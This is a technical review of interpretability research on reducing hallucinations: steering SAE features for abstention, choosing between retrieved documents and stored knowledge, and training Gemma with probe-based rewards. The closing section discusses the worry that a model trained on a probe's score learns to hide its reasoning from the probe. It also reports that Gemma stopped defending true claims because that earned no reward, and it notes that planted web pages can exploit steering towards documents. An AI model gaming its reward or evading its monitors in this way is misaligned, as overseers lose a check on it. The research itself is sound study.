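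Stronger steering did not always make the model abstain more cleanly. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player it doesn't know, was born in Berlin. At a strength of 200 it answered that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it could not find him. At 500, still within the chosen range, it replied that the question seemed to be about a professional soccer player, which was also made up, because the data set contains only basketball players.

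### Staying within the natural range

Che and Li repeated the experiment with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature did so with an AUROC of 0.75. Steering at α = 400 raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33.0% to 79.0%. This reproduces the original effect, but its size depends on how abstentions are counted. Ferrando and colleagues had counted them by searching the responses for stock phrases, a method that would have put the steered figure at 92%. Che and Li instead used a language model as judge and told it not to count a response as an abstention if it gave an actual answer, however hedged. The judge agreed well with human labels on a separate set of 574 responses.

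A feature's natural range is the set of values it takes on real, unedited inputs. On another 400 questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity feature had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. The published steering raises it to about 118. Che and Li therefore set the feature at the last token of the name to either 15.5, which only about 5% of unedited values exceed, or 117.8.

| Unknown-entity feature | Abstentions in 400 questions | Change (95% interval) |
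|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 148 (37.0%) | – |
| Set to 15.5 | 154 (38.5%) | +1.5 points (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| Set to 117.8 | 196 (49.0%) | +12.0 points |

A high but natural value made almost no difference, and the interval includes zero. Even the extreme value added only 12 points, compared with 46 for the published steering. The published version also edits the tokens after the name, so much of its effect probably comes from those edits.

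The feature's encoder vector and decoder direction line up only partly. Adding one unit of the decoder direction raises the encoder's reading by about 0.28, so α = 400 moves it by about 113. The plain clamping formula, h + (c − z)d, would have fallen well short of the requested value. To set the feature exactly, Che and Li divided the change by this factor of about 0.28.

Another test of the known-entity feature used pairs of questions that differ only in how familiar the entity's name is. For example, "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" ask about the same video game, but the full name is more familiar. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised both accuracy, by 11.2 points, and the value of the known-entity feature. If the feature carried this advantage, copying its value from the common-name question into the rare-name one should also have raised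 accuracy. Instead, accuracy changed by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6. Copying the whole activation at the same token raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the activation there contains information that helps the model answer, but this one feature does not carry it.

Edits within the natural range can be large enough to change a model's behavior. When Che and Li set their direction for refusing instructions to its natural average for refused prompts, refusals rose by 29 points.

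### Installation, removal and rescue

Using one fixed value for every question is a fairly blunt test. Che and Li also exchanged values between matched questions. Let c₀ be a question about a known entity and c₁ a question of the same type about an unknown one. Z₀ and Z₁ are the feature's natural values on the two questions, and Y(c, Z) is the rate of abstention on question c when the feature has value Z. The natural gap is

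D = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀).

Installation copies the value from the unknown entity into the question about the known one and measures how much of the gap appears:

installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / D.

Removal copies the value in the other direction and measures how much of the gap disappears:

removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / D.

An installation result of 1 means the feature's natural value is enough to produce the usual amount of abstention. A removal result of 1 means abstention falls to the level for known entities when the feature is set to its known-entity value.

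Rescue asks whether the effect of an earlier layer passes through the feature. The researchers first edit an earlier layer so that the model abstains less on the unknown entity. They then restore the feature to its natural value in a later layer, with the earlier edit still in place. If Y_U is the rate after the first edit and Y_R the rate after the restoration,

rescue = [Y_R − Y_U] / [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U].

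For example, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a gap of 179. Installing one direction raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280, or 0.89 of the gap (160/179). Removing it lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 287, or 0.07 of the gap (12/179). For rescue, the earlier edit lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction brought them back to 262, recovering 0.26 of the loss (13/50).

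The Llama direction, like those in the previous section, was the difference between the averages for known and unknown entities. Che and Li also fitted one for Gemma to check whether the weak results came from the SAE features rather than from familiarity itself.

| What was exchanged | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
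| Difference in averages, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Difference in averages, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

For the two published features, all four intervals include zero, and they are wide because Gemma had only 148 matched pairs. Installing the unknown-entity feature could plausibly account for anything from nothing to about a third of the gap (−0.10 to 0.34). The experiment makes it unlikely that this feature accounts for most of the gap, but does not rule out a smaller role.

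The two averaged directions do better, but they behave differently in each model. In Llama, inserting the direction's value is nearly enough to cause abstention, but removing it barely reduces abstention, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information or compensate for the edit. In Gemma, removing the value has a much larger effect than inserting it. A developer who tested only insertion would conclude that the Llama direction is central to abstention and the Gemma one is minor, while testing only removal would suggest the reverse.

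### A larger model

In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning. The best SAE feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81. An ordinary probe at the next layer reached 0.89, and a difference in averages reached 0.86. The intervals for the feature and the probe overlap, so the SAE provides a feature that people can inspect but does not improve detection.

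Steering that one feature did not improve calibration, here meaning the model's choice of when to decline. Vicentino then ablated the top 200 features together, about 0.3% of the dictionary. This changed the model's behaviour more than ablating 200 random features did, by four to eight standard deviations, which would normally count as good evidence that a method works. But when a second language model checked the answers about known entities, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. The intervention had made the model answer more often, but with made-up answers. A comparison with random features shows only that the chosen features affect the behaviour, so someone still has to read the answers to tell whether they have improved.

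The starting figures are strange, though, because a model that answers correctly only 8% of the time does not seem to know these entities in any useful sense. Either the questions were very hard or the labels reflected a different standard from the judge's. The rise in wrong answers is large enough to take seriously, but the share of correct answers was already too low to fall much.

### Invented names

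Invented entities make a cleaner test because any specific answer about them is wrong. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A probe told the two groups apart perfectly from layer 5 onwards (AUROC 1.0) on questions left out of its training.

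This may partly reflect spelling. The length of the name's input vector, before the first layer processes it, already allowed correct classification 83% of the time. Galeone and colleagues reply that one attention head also separated obscure real entities from well-known ones almost perfectly, which is evidence against a purely superficial cue.

Steering was much less successful than detection. The difference in average activation between invented and real entities also detected the invented ones perfectly, but adding it while the model answered made the model decline less often and invent more. Another SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined, and it spoiled two correct answers.

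Galeone and colleagues got better results with a direction built from the output vectors that the model uses to score next tokens. They averaged the vectors for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". The resulting direction also works as a detector. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 cut the share of fabricated answers from about 70% to about 40% on 100 invented entities and caused no refusals on 50 real ones.

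They built a second direction the same way from words typical of refusals, such as "No" and "cannot". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, so the direction that detects an invented name is nearly perpendicular to the one that produces a refusal. The exact angle depends on the choice of words. For example, "I" is on the promoted side of both lists, while "It" is on opposite sides in the two lists.

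Their partial fix is to turn the detection direction slightly towards refusal:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_refuse⊥,

where d_refuse⊥ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detection direction. At θ = 15°, the mixture contains 97% of the first and 26% of the second. Galeone and colleagues tested it on harder questions:

| Questions | Number | Without steering | With the rotated direction |
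|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora | 30 | 13% declined | 60% declined |
| Obvious inventions, such as Karvistan | 30 | 40% declined | 73% declined |
| Real entities | 55 | none declined | 1 declined |

An increase from 13% to 60% with one mistaken refusal is a good result for such a simple edit, even if it amounts to only 14 more questions out of 30. The rotation's contribution is less clear. The angle came from a trial with 20 invented entities in which every angle gave between 80% and 90%, including 85% for no rotation. The harder test did not include the unrotated direction. Across both kinds of invention, the share of questions the model did not decline fell from 73% to 33% with the rotated direction. The unrotated direction had already produced a similar drop on the other set, from about 70% to about 40%.

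The angle is also a poor guide to behaviour. Llama-3.2-1B has nearly the same geometry, with a cosine of 0.20, and declines every question about an invented entity without steering. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle cannot predict whether steering will work. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine was 0.13, but the same intervention had much less effect.

### Using these signals to reduce false answers

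Detecting unfamiliar names, making a model abstain, and explaining why it normally abstains are separate problems, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. The evidence for detection is good. Four groups found usable signals in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, counting the related direction from Sadeghi and Becker described in the previous section. Steering can make a model abstain, but the method is crude. It often requires values far outside the natural range, and it also suppresses correct answers. The explanation has the weakest support, since Che and Li's results count against the idea that the chat model's abstention depends mainly on either of the two published features.

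Part of the original paper still holds, since Che and Li confirmed Ferrando and colleagues' claim that the directions can change whether the model abstains. The finding that a lasting edit lowered abstention by blocking the direction throughout the network also remains unchallenged. Che and Li's removal test changes only one layer and token, so the direction may matter more across the whole network than the test suggests, as their direction for refusing instructions did.

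Developers can reduce false answers without steering. Software that can read the activations could run a probe on the name and, if the name looks unfamiliar, search for a document or warn the user. A missed case would leave the user no worse off than today, and a false alarm would only cause an unnecessary search or warning. Developers can also use probes as rewards in further training. For these uses, the detector does not have to be part of the model's own mechanism, but it must work on the names users ask about. In Che and Li's test, the unknown-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.75, which means that a random known entity looks less familiar than a random unknown one a quarter of the time.

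Other researchers are more optimistic about steering. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, extracted directions linked to made-up facts about unknown entities and report that steering with them changes the model's behaviour with little disruption. Yang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, train the benefit of such steering into the model, so there is no need to monitor and edit activations while it runs. Neither result conflicts with Che and Li's, which concerns what normally determines the model's behaviour.

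Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 9 billion weights, and the largest is Vicentino's 27-billion-weight Qwen. The weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B could mean that larger models are harder to steer this way, or only that the strength and layers chosen for the 2B model do not suit them. Ferrando and colleagues also discarded every entity for which the model got exactly one attribute right, yet models may well be most prone to mixing facts with inventions about these half-known people and places.

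## Steering the choice between stored knowledge and a supplied document

Many applications search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. These documents can contradict the knowledge stored in the model's weights, or its memory. Suppose a user asks who the mayor of a town is, and the answer is Ana Ruiz according to the training text but Ben Cole according to an article in the prompt. The article is wrong if Ruiz is still mayor. If Cole took office after the training data ended, the model's memory is out of date, and steering with a truthfulness direction cannot add the missing fact.

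How often models follow a supplied document over their stored knowledge varies widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier studies and attributes much of the variation to the quality of the evidence. In one study, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in the passage. In another, they followed fluently written counter-evidence 96% of the time. Contradictory text also misleads large recent models. GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that call for stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

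The wording of a claim also affects whether a model follows it. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B false claims about the colours of familiar objects. The model followed about 90% of the claims presented with high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") but only 14% of those presented as an unverified rumour. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the most consistent sign that a model will not follow a document is that the fact in question changes over time or is disputed. This is a problem because a model's stored knowledge is most likely to be out of date on facts that change.

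### Finding features for each source

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, first tested whether a model's activations show that a supplied passage conflicts with its stored knowledge. They gave Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B questions with a passage that either agreed with that knowledge or contradicted it, and trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the activation at the last token. The probes worked best in the middle layers. Such a probe can detect that the two sources disagree, but not which one is correct.

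Their steering method, SpARE, starts from prompts that contain a conflict and sorts them by whether the model answered from the document or from memory. It passes the last token's activation through an SAE and calculates each feature's mutual information with the model's choice:

I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z) P(y))].

Z is the feature's value and Y is the source of the answer. Their mutual information is zero if the value is independent of the source. It reaches its maximum of one bit if the model uses each source half the time and the feature is active exactly when the model follows the document. SpARE keeps the features with the highest scores. It labels those that are stronger on average when the model follows the document as document features, and the others as memory features. In Gemma, the method selects about 0.05% of the features in six layers, which is more than 50 per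 layer.

To steer towards memory, SpARE removes document features and adds memory features:

r_i = min(z_i, c_i)

a_i = max(m_i − z_i, 0)

h' = h + α Σ (a_i − r_i) d_i.

Here c_i is a document feature's average value when the model follows the document, and m_i is a memory feature's average value when the model follows its memory. Each is zero for features of the other type. Swapping c and m steers the model towards the document.

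Suppose that on the mayor question a document feature has a value of 3 and an average of 2, while a memory feature has a value of 1 and an average of 4. SpARE subtracts 2 from the document feature and adds 3 to the memory feature, with both changes multiplied by a strength α. With α = 1, the features end at 1 and 4, which are ordinary values. But Zhao and colleagues used strengths between 1.8 and 3. With α = 2, the features end at −1 and 7, and −1 is outside the natural range. Success at these strengths therefore does not show that the model normally chooses its source this way.

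SpARE adds this change to the original activation, as clamping does. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the activation with an edited reconstruction instead, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

### Accuracy in both directions

The tests used two sets of questions, NQ-Swap and MacNoise, with passages that support a substitute for the original answer, so the document is always the false source. Steering towards memory succeeds if the model gives the original answer, and steering towards the document succeeds if it gives the substitute. "Prompt" in the table means three worked examples in the prompt that show the model which source to follow. All figures are percentages of questions.

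| Questions and model | Memory: unsteered | Prompt | SpARE | Document: unsteered | Prompt | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B | 26.6 | 43.7 | 47.5 | 42.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| NQ-Swap, Llama 2 7B | 22.2 | 31.7 | 43.8 | 41.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | 26.3 | 43.1 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| MacNoise, Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 29.5 | 30.7 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 92.2 |
| MacNoise, Llama 2 7B | 22.4 | 31.2 | 35.4 | 62.4 | 47.5 | 87.3 |
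| MacNoise, Gemma 2 9B | 17.1 | 21.9 | 35.5 | 59.3 | 47.2 | 88.0 |

SpARE shifts models' answers substantially in both directions, but it is much better at making a model repeat a false passage than ignore one. Even when steered towards memory, every model gave the original answer less than half the time.

Zhao and colleagues also compared SpARE with three methods that edit activations without an SAE and two that adjust next-token probabilities. SpARE had the best score in every column, sometimes by a small margin. On MacNoise, replacing the activation with an average from document-following prompts brought Llama 2 to 86.9%, against SpARE's 87.3%. Putting examples in the prompt came within five points of SpARE on NQ-Swap for Llama 3 and Gemma, but on MacNoise, examples meant to favour the document made the models follow it less often than they did without examples.

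### Steering with fewer features

Mutual information measures correlation, so a feature can score well even if it doesn't affect the choice. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) amplified SpARE's document features in Gemma 2 9B one at a time. In the two layers they show, most features had little effect, but a few worked better alone than all the layer's selected features together.

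The KPI method is meant to find these few features. It takes the ten highest-scoring document features in each of a range of layers, amplifies each one separately on ten questions, and records which features rise most in the same layer and later ones. It then builds a graph in which an arrow from one feature to another means that amplifying the first strongly raises the second. Features with many incoming arrows are candidates for steering. KPI tests these individually on 200 questions, finds the layer with the most effective one, and steers with the top candidates in that layer and the layers before it. This leaves 8 to 15 features per model. Building the graph for Gemma took about four hours on one GPU.

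Zhang and colleagues tested steering only towards the document, using questions where the model had kept its original answer despite the altered passage. The table gives the percentage of these questions where steering made the model switch to the substitute answer.

| Questions and model | SpARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B | 68.8 | 72.8 |
| NQ-Swap, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | 69.5 | 79.3 |
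| MacNoise, Llama 3 8B | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| MacNoise, Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| MacNoise, Gemma 2 9B | 43.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 56.7 | 66.8 |

Zhang and colleagues report that KPI improves accuracy by 18% on average over the best earlier method. This matches the relative increase from 56.7 to 66.8, or about 10 percentage points. More than half of the gain comes from Gemma on MacNoise, where they say SpARE's choice of layers was poor. Without that result, the average gain is 5.6 points.

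The reduction in side effects is more consistent. On questions that the models had answered almost perfectly from a passage that did not conflict with their stored knowledge, accuracy stayed between 95% and 99% with KPI but fell to between 77% and 95% with SpARE. Gemma scored 62.6% on school mathematics problems without steering, 61% to 62% with KPI and 53% to 55% with SpARE. KPI still lowers some models' scores. Llama 3 8B fell from 38.2% to 33.0% on the same problems when the features were chosen on NQ-Swap.

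The two groups disagree about whether removing features helps. Zhao and colleagues found that adding features without removing any worked worse than no steering at all. KPI only adds features, yet it beats the full version of SpARE. Zhang and colleagues found removal less effective and harder to control in early trials. Removal may matter less when the added features are better chosen, but neither group tested this directly.

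It is also unclear whether using fewer features is better in general. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that selecting the features with the highest statistical scores works poorly, but its solution is to add features whose directions resemble those of the chosen ones. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Gemma's most important document feature, in layer 28, also has close counterparts in neighbouring layers. Adding its direction in an earlier layer worked about as well. The feature seems to make later attention heads attend more to the answer in the passage.

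### A single direction

An SAE may be unnecessary if the useful features point in similar directions. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations on plain questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and on the same questions preceded by a sentence such as "The capital of France is Lyon." They subtracted the second average from the first at the layer where the angle between the two was largest. Adding this difference at the prompt's last token makes the model favour its stored knowledge, and subtracting it makes the model favour the document.

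They compared this with SpARE on four models of 7 to 9 billion weights. The single direction scored higher in 12 of 16 comparisons, usually by two to five points. This weakens Zhao and colleagues' explanation that earlier methods did poorly because dense activations mix too many concepts to be edited precisely. Like the other methods, the single direction makes some answers worse when there is no conflict. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B had always answered correctly, steering towards memory lowered accuracy to between 81% and 98%, depending on the data set, and steering towards the document lowered it to between 86% and 92%. A developer could limit this damage by steering only when a probe detects a conflict.

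The steering direction worked much better on some new datasets than on others. Lou and colleagues fitted it on NQ-Swap, then used it to steer Llama towards memory on four other sets of questions. The share of answers from memory rose most on ParaConflict, from 15.8% to 83.9%, and least on CounterFact, from 35.7% to 38.9%. Attention heads seem similarly unstable. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that heads that favour the document can switch to favouring memory after a slight change in the conflict between the two.

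Shih and colleagues tested whether a model normally uses such a direction. They fitted one to the difference between claims made with high and low authority, then swapped its natural values between matching prompts at eight layers. On average, one swap closed 34% of the difference in behaviour in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. The paper reports 68%, 56% and 30% because it adds together the effects of swapping both ways, so a complete reversal would score 200%. The direction therefore contributes to the model's choice but does not explain most of it. It was also fairly specific to its task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours had about 15% of the effect of one learned from materials.

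### Which source is true

For the mayor question, the two steering directions have these results when they work:

| Steering | Ruiz is still mayor (document wrong) | Cole has taken office (memory wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards memory | "Ruiz", true | "Ruiz", false |
| Towards the document | "Cole", false | "Cole", true |

The model has the same weights and reads the same prompt in both columns, so its activations are identical, and no feature or probe can distinguish the two situations, however well it detects the conflict. Clues in the prompt, such as the article's date, might help a model guess better, but the features described here track which source the model follows, not whether that source is right. If both names are wrong, steering in either direction won't produce a true answer.

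High scores for following documents are easy to misread. Lou and colleagues report that steering raised Llama's score from 62% to 82% on RGB, a test in which the supplied documents are deliberately false and the model succeeds by following them. On CRAG, where the model must answer from retrieved passages that may be outdated or irrelevant, scores rose by only 1 to 3 points across the four models. Steering towards documents also gives more influence to whoever writes them, including someone who plants a false page for the search to find.

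Something outside the model therefore has to determine whether to steer it toward its stored knowledge or the document. This could be a person who knows that the documents come from a well-maintained database, a rule that compares a document's date with the end of the training data, or, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, a second model that acts as a critic. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model should follow the retrieved evidence, which is reasonable for a company's current price list but risky for pages from the open web.

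Steering a model towards a supplied document can help when the model keeps giving an outdated answer despite a reliable source. Steering it towards stored knowledge is less clearly useful, because a developer who knows that a document is false can simply leave it out of the prompt.

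## Using a model's own features to train it to correct false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the chat version of Gemma 3 12B with rewards from probes, rather than steering it while it runs. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result cheaply. Checking a biography means looking up every name and date, which is too expensive to do millions of times, so they trained probes to do most of the checking.

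All seven authors work at Goodfire, the interpretability company that developed the method. Goodfire advertises the main results on *Large Language Models*, a page for customers.

### Finding and repairing false claims

To get labeled examples for the probes, Prasad and colleagues had Gemma answer about 21,000 questions four times each. The questions call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the verifiable claims and checked each one twice by web search. Of nearly five million claims, it labeled 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported. The rest lacked enough information or got conflicting labels.

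One probe uses Gemma's activations at each token to mark where claims begin and end. A second probe uses the activations across a claim to estimate the probability that the claim is false, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. Both probes are small networks with attention, so they can represent functions that a linear probe (w·h + b) cannot.

If the estimated probability is at least 0.7, Gemma gets a separate prompt telling it that a grader has flagged the claim in a student's answer. Gemma then chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short continuation. In one case, it had cited a nonexistent 2018 article on thermoelectric materials. It retracted the citation by writing that it was not familiar with the article and that the reader should check it.

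Before training, Gemma maintained 39% of the 1.14 million false claims it was given. Gemini judged only 15% of its corrections successful, compared with 69% of its retractions. Gemini's grades on about 660,000 of these corrections and retractions served as labels for two more probes. One estimates whether a correction has fixed the error, and the other estimates whether a retraction has withdrawn the right part of the claim.

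### How the reward works

The original Gemma first reads each repair and checks that it is legible and specific and does what it was meant to do. An illegible repair scores −0.2, and one that fails another check scores 0. The rest get

R_correct = clip(p_c)

R_retract = 0.65 · clip(p_r − λ),

where p_c and p_r are the probes' estimated probabilities of success and clip keeps a value between 0.1 and 0.95. Corrections that are not specific enough to replace the original claim fully can earn at most 0.65.

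Retractions are easier than corrections, so λ makes them less rewarding when they become too common. If r is the current share of retractions, each training step changes λ to

λ + 0.2(r − 0.4).

The published results show why this was necessary. After 60 training steps, Gemma successfully retracted about 50% of the false claims the probes had caught, but it corrected fewer than 3%, down from 4% before training. By the end of training, at step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%. The combined percentage hardly changed, so the later training mainly replaced retractions with corrections.

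Each update compares 32 attempts to repair the same claim. For an attempt y, it is roughly proportional to

(R(y) − R̄) ∇ log π(y),

where R̄ is the average reward of the 32 attempts and π(y) is the probability that the model writes y. Attempts that score above the average become more likely.

A model could raise its score without writing better repairs, by changing its activations so that the probes score the same text higher. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues passed each repair through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applied the reward probes to that copy's activations, so the score depended only on the text. The model could still find wording that the probes score too highly. The checks on legibility and specificity make this harder, as does a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

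### What the 58% reduction consists of

On 999 test questions, the whole system reduced false claims by 58%. The published counts, averaged over three runs, show where the reduction comes from:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction from the original total |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained Gemma with repairs placed in its text | 9.6 | 35% |
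| After counting the repairs themselves | 7.4 | 13% |

The trained weights give the 10% without the probes. The trained model makes about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6), so the 10% does not come from saying less.

The largest part of the reduction in false claims comes from adding repairs to an answer while Gemma is still writing it. The rest of the answer then contains fewer false claims, perhaps because Gemma no longer builds on an early error or because the corrections prompt it to be more careful. Gemma also makes slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer. Much of this effect does not need the new training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's post about the work, reports that the same effect reduces false claims by 24.9% in the original Gemma. Counting the repairs as well, the reduction for the original Gemma with the probes is about 31%.

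The trained model also reaches 31% when repairs are not placed in the text. Here, a false claim counts as resolved if the model produced a good repair separately, even though the answer itself is unchanged.

The 58% result uses best-of-32 sampling. For each flagged claim, Gemma writes 32 repairs. The system finds the most common of the three actions among them, then uses the reward probe to pick the best repair of that type. The extra sampling adds little, since the published counts give about 57% with a single attempt.

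The repairs are the weakest part. The probes detected 56% of the false claims that the trained model still made. Of the detected claims, Gemini graded 22% as fixed, 36% as correctly retracted and 42% as badly handled, so only about one in eight of the remaining false claims was corrected. The false statement also stays in the answer, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that". Some fixes contain little new information. In one, Gemma replaced an invented collision on a particular highway, given as an example of severe bleeding, with the general causes of blood loss.

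Training also reduced the share of wrongly flagged true claims that Gemma maintained, from about 37% to almost none. This happened because maintaining a claim is never rewarded, and the reward probes were trained only on repairs of false claims. About one true claim per answer is lost this way. The 58% already subtracts these losses, but that average may not matter to a reader who sees a correct date withdrawn.

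In about 3% of answers, a bad repair disrupted everything that followed. For example, when asked about the US court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a detail and later wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

Other side effects were small. Accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers, Gemini chose the trained model's 508 times out of 999.

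### The cost of labels and the dependence on Gemini

Training needed about 9.8 million rewards over the first 300 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost $344,064, compared with $3,818 of computing time for the probes and text checks. They base their claim that the method is about 90 times cheaper per rewarded repair on these figures.

The comparison leaves out the cost of training the probes. At the same price per search, grading the 660,000 repairs would have cost about $23,000, which reduces the saving in a single run to about 13 times. The saving is still large, and it grows if developers can reuse the probes.

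Gemma's written scores of its own repairs would not have worked as the reward. In one test, the original model wrote 256 repairs for each flagged claim. Selecting the best repair with the probes resolved about 34% of the false claims, while selecting it with Gemma's written scores resolved about 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores led the model to make more false claims. The activations evidently contain information about a repair's quality that is missing from the written scores. Goodfire suggests this may be because a model is uncertain whether a task calls for facts or fiction, or because earlier training rewarded confident invention.

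Reinforcement learning also did better than ordinary training on the same labeled repairs. Ordinary training cut false claims by 39% with repairs placed in the text and by 10% without. Prasad and colleagues ran that comparison only once.

Gemini labeled the data for all four probes and graded the final results, using the same prompts and search tools for both. If Gemini wrongly rejects a certain kind of true claim, the probes can learn the same mistake, and the evaluation will count it as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report an error rate from these checks. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, an essay on training with model internals, mentions a reproduction of the method by Silico, Goodfire's own training platform. A replication by another group with a different grader would be stronger evidence.

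### Training one layer to reproduce steering

CASAL, which Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) developed at Meta and New York University, has the narrower aim of teaching a model to decline to answer short factual questions when it cannot answer them. It does not try to correct claims. It trains one layer to produce the steered activations itself, which builds the effect of steering into the weights.

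The method first asks the model each question ten times and compares the answers with an answer key. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. Questions in between are discarded. At one chosen layer, CASAL takes the activation at the question's last token, a(x), and averages it over each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction for unknown questions, and the reverse serves for known ones:

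v_u = ā_u − ā_k, v_k = −v_u.

Each question then gets a target, the original activation plus a steering vector:

t(x) = a(x) + αv.

Training adjusts part of the layer so that its new output, a'(x), comes close to this target. The loss is

L = E_u‖t_u(x) − a'(x)‖² + E_k‖t_k(x) − a'(x)‖²,

where E_u and E_k are averages over the unknown and known questions.

For example, suppose the average activations are (3, 1) for unknown questions and (1, 1) for known ones, so v_u = (2, 0). With α = 1, an unknown question with activation (3, 2) gets the target (5, 2), and a known one with activation (1, 0) gets (−1, 0). The layer learns to move the two groups apart. The loss includes no term for the words the model writes, so the method relies on later layers to turn the shifted activations into abstentions or answers.

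Training with CASAL takes little computation because it works on a single layer at a single token, while ordinary fine-tuning has to run the whole network to calculate the probability of each word in the answer. Yang and colleagues report that CASAL needs about 30 times less computation per token than LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning designed to use fewer resources. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat three standard training methods that used 12,800.

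Across three sets of questions, CASAL reduced the hallucination rate by about 30% to 40%. Here this is the share of unknown questions that the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. The table shows what happened on questions the model did know:

| Questions | Refused before | Refused after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 18.2% | 19.9% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| TriviaQA | 7.9% | 7.3% | 95.8% | 95.3% |
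| EntityQA | 8.9% | 6.8% | 88.6% | 89.9% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that CASAL does not degrade performance on known questions. This holds for TriviaQA and EntityQA, but performance on PopQA fell by six points. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning changed by less than half a point. Yang and colleagues also report that the method works on unfamiliar kinds of questions and in models that process images.

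CASAL labels a question as unknown even if the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering barely affected such confident errors. CASAL's hallucination rate combines confident and uncertain errors, so the overall improvement doesn't show whether training a layer works better on confident errors than steering does.

### Learning to satisfy the probe

Some AI safety researchers call training on a probe's score "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* describes their worry that a model penalized for bad thoughts the probe detects will learn to have the same thoughts in a form the probe misses. Developers would then lose both the improvement they wanted and a tool for checking the model.

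Prasad and colleagues have some evidence that Gemma did not learn only to exploit quirks of the probes. Its reward during training came from the probes and text checks, but Gemini separately judged that the share of caught false claims Gemma resolved in a single attempt rose from 17% to 52%. Exploiting the probes alone should not have improved Gemini's grades so much. The reward probes also still worked on the trained model. Choosing repairs with its own activations or with those of the frozen original gave the same success rate, about 55%. But these checks cover only 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training could change the result. The disappearance of "maintain" is a milder form of the same problem, in which Gemma learned what earned reward and stopped defending true claims.

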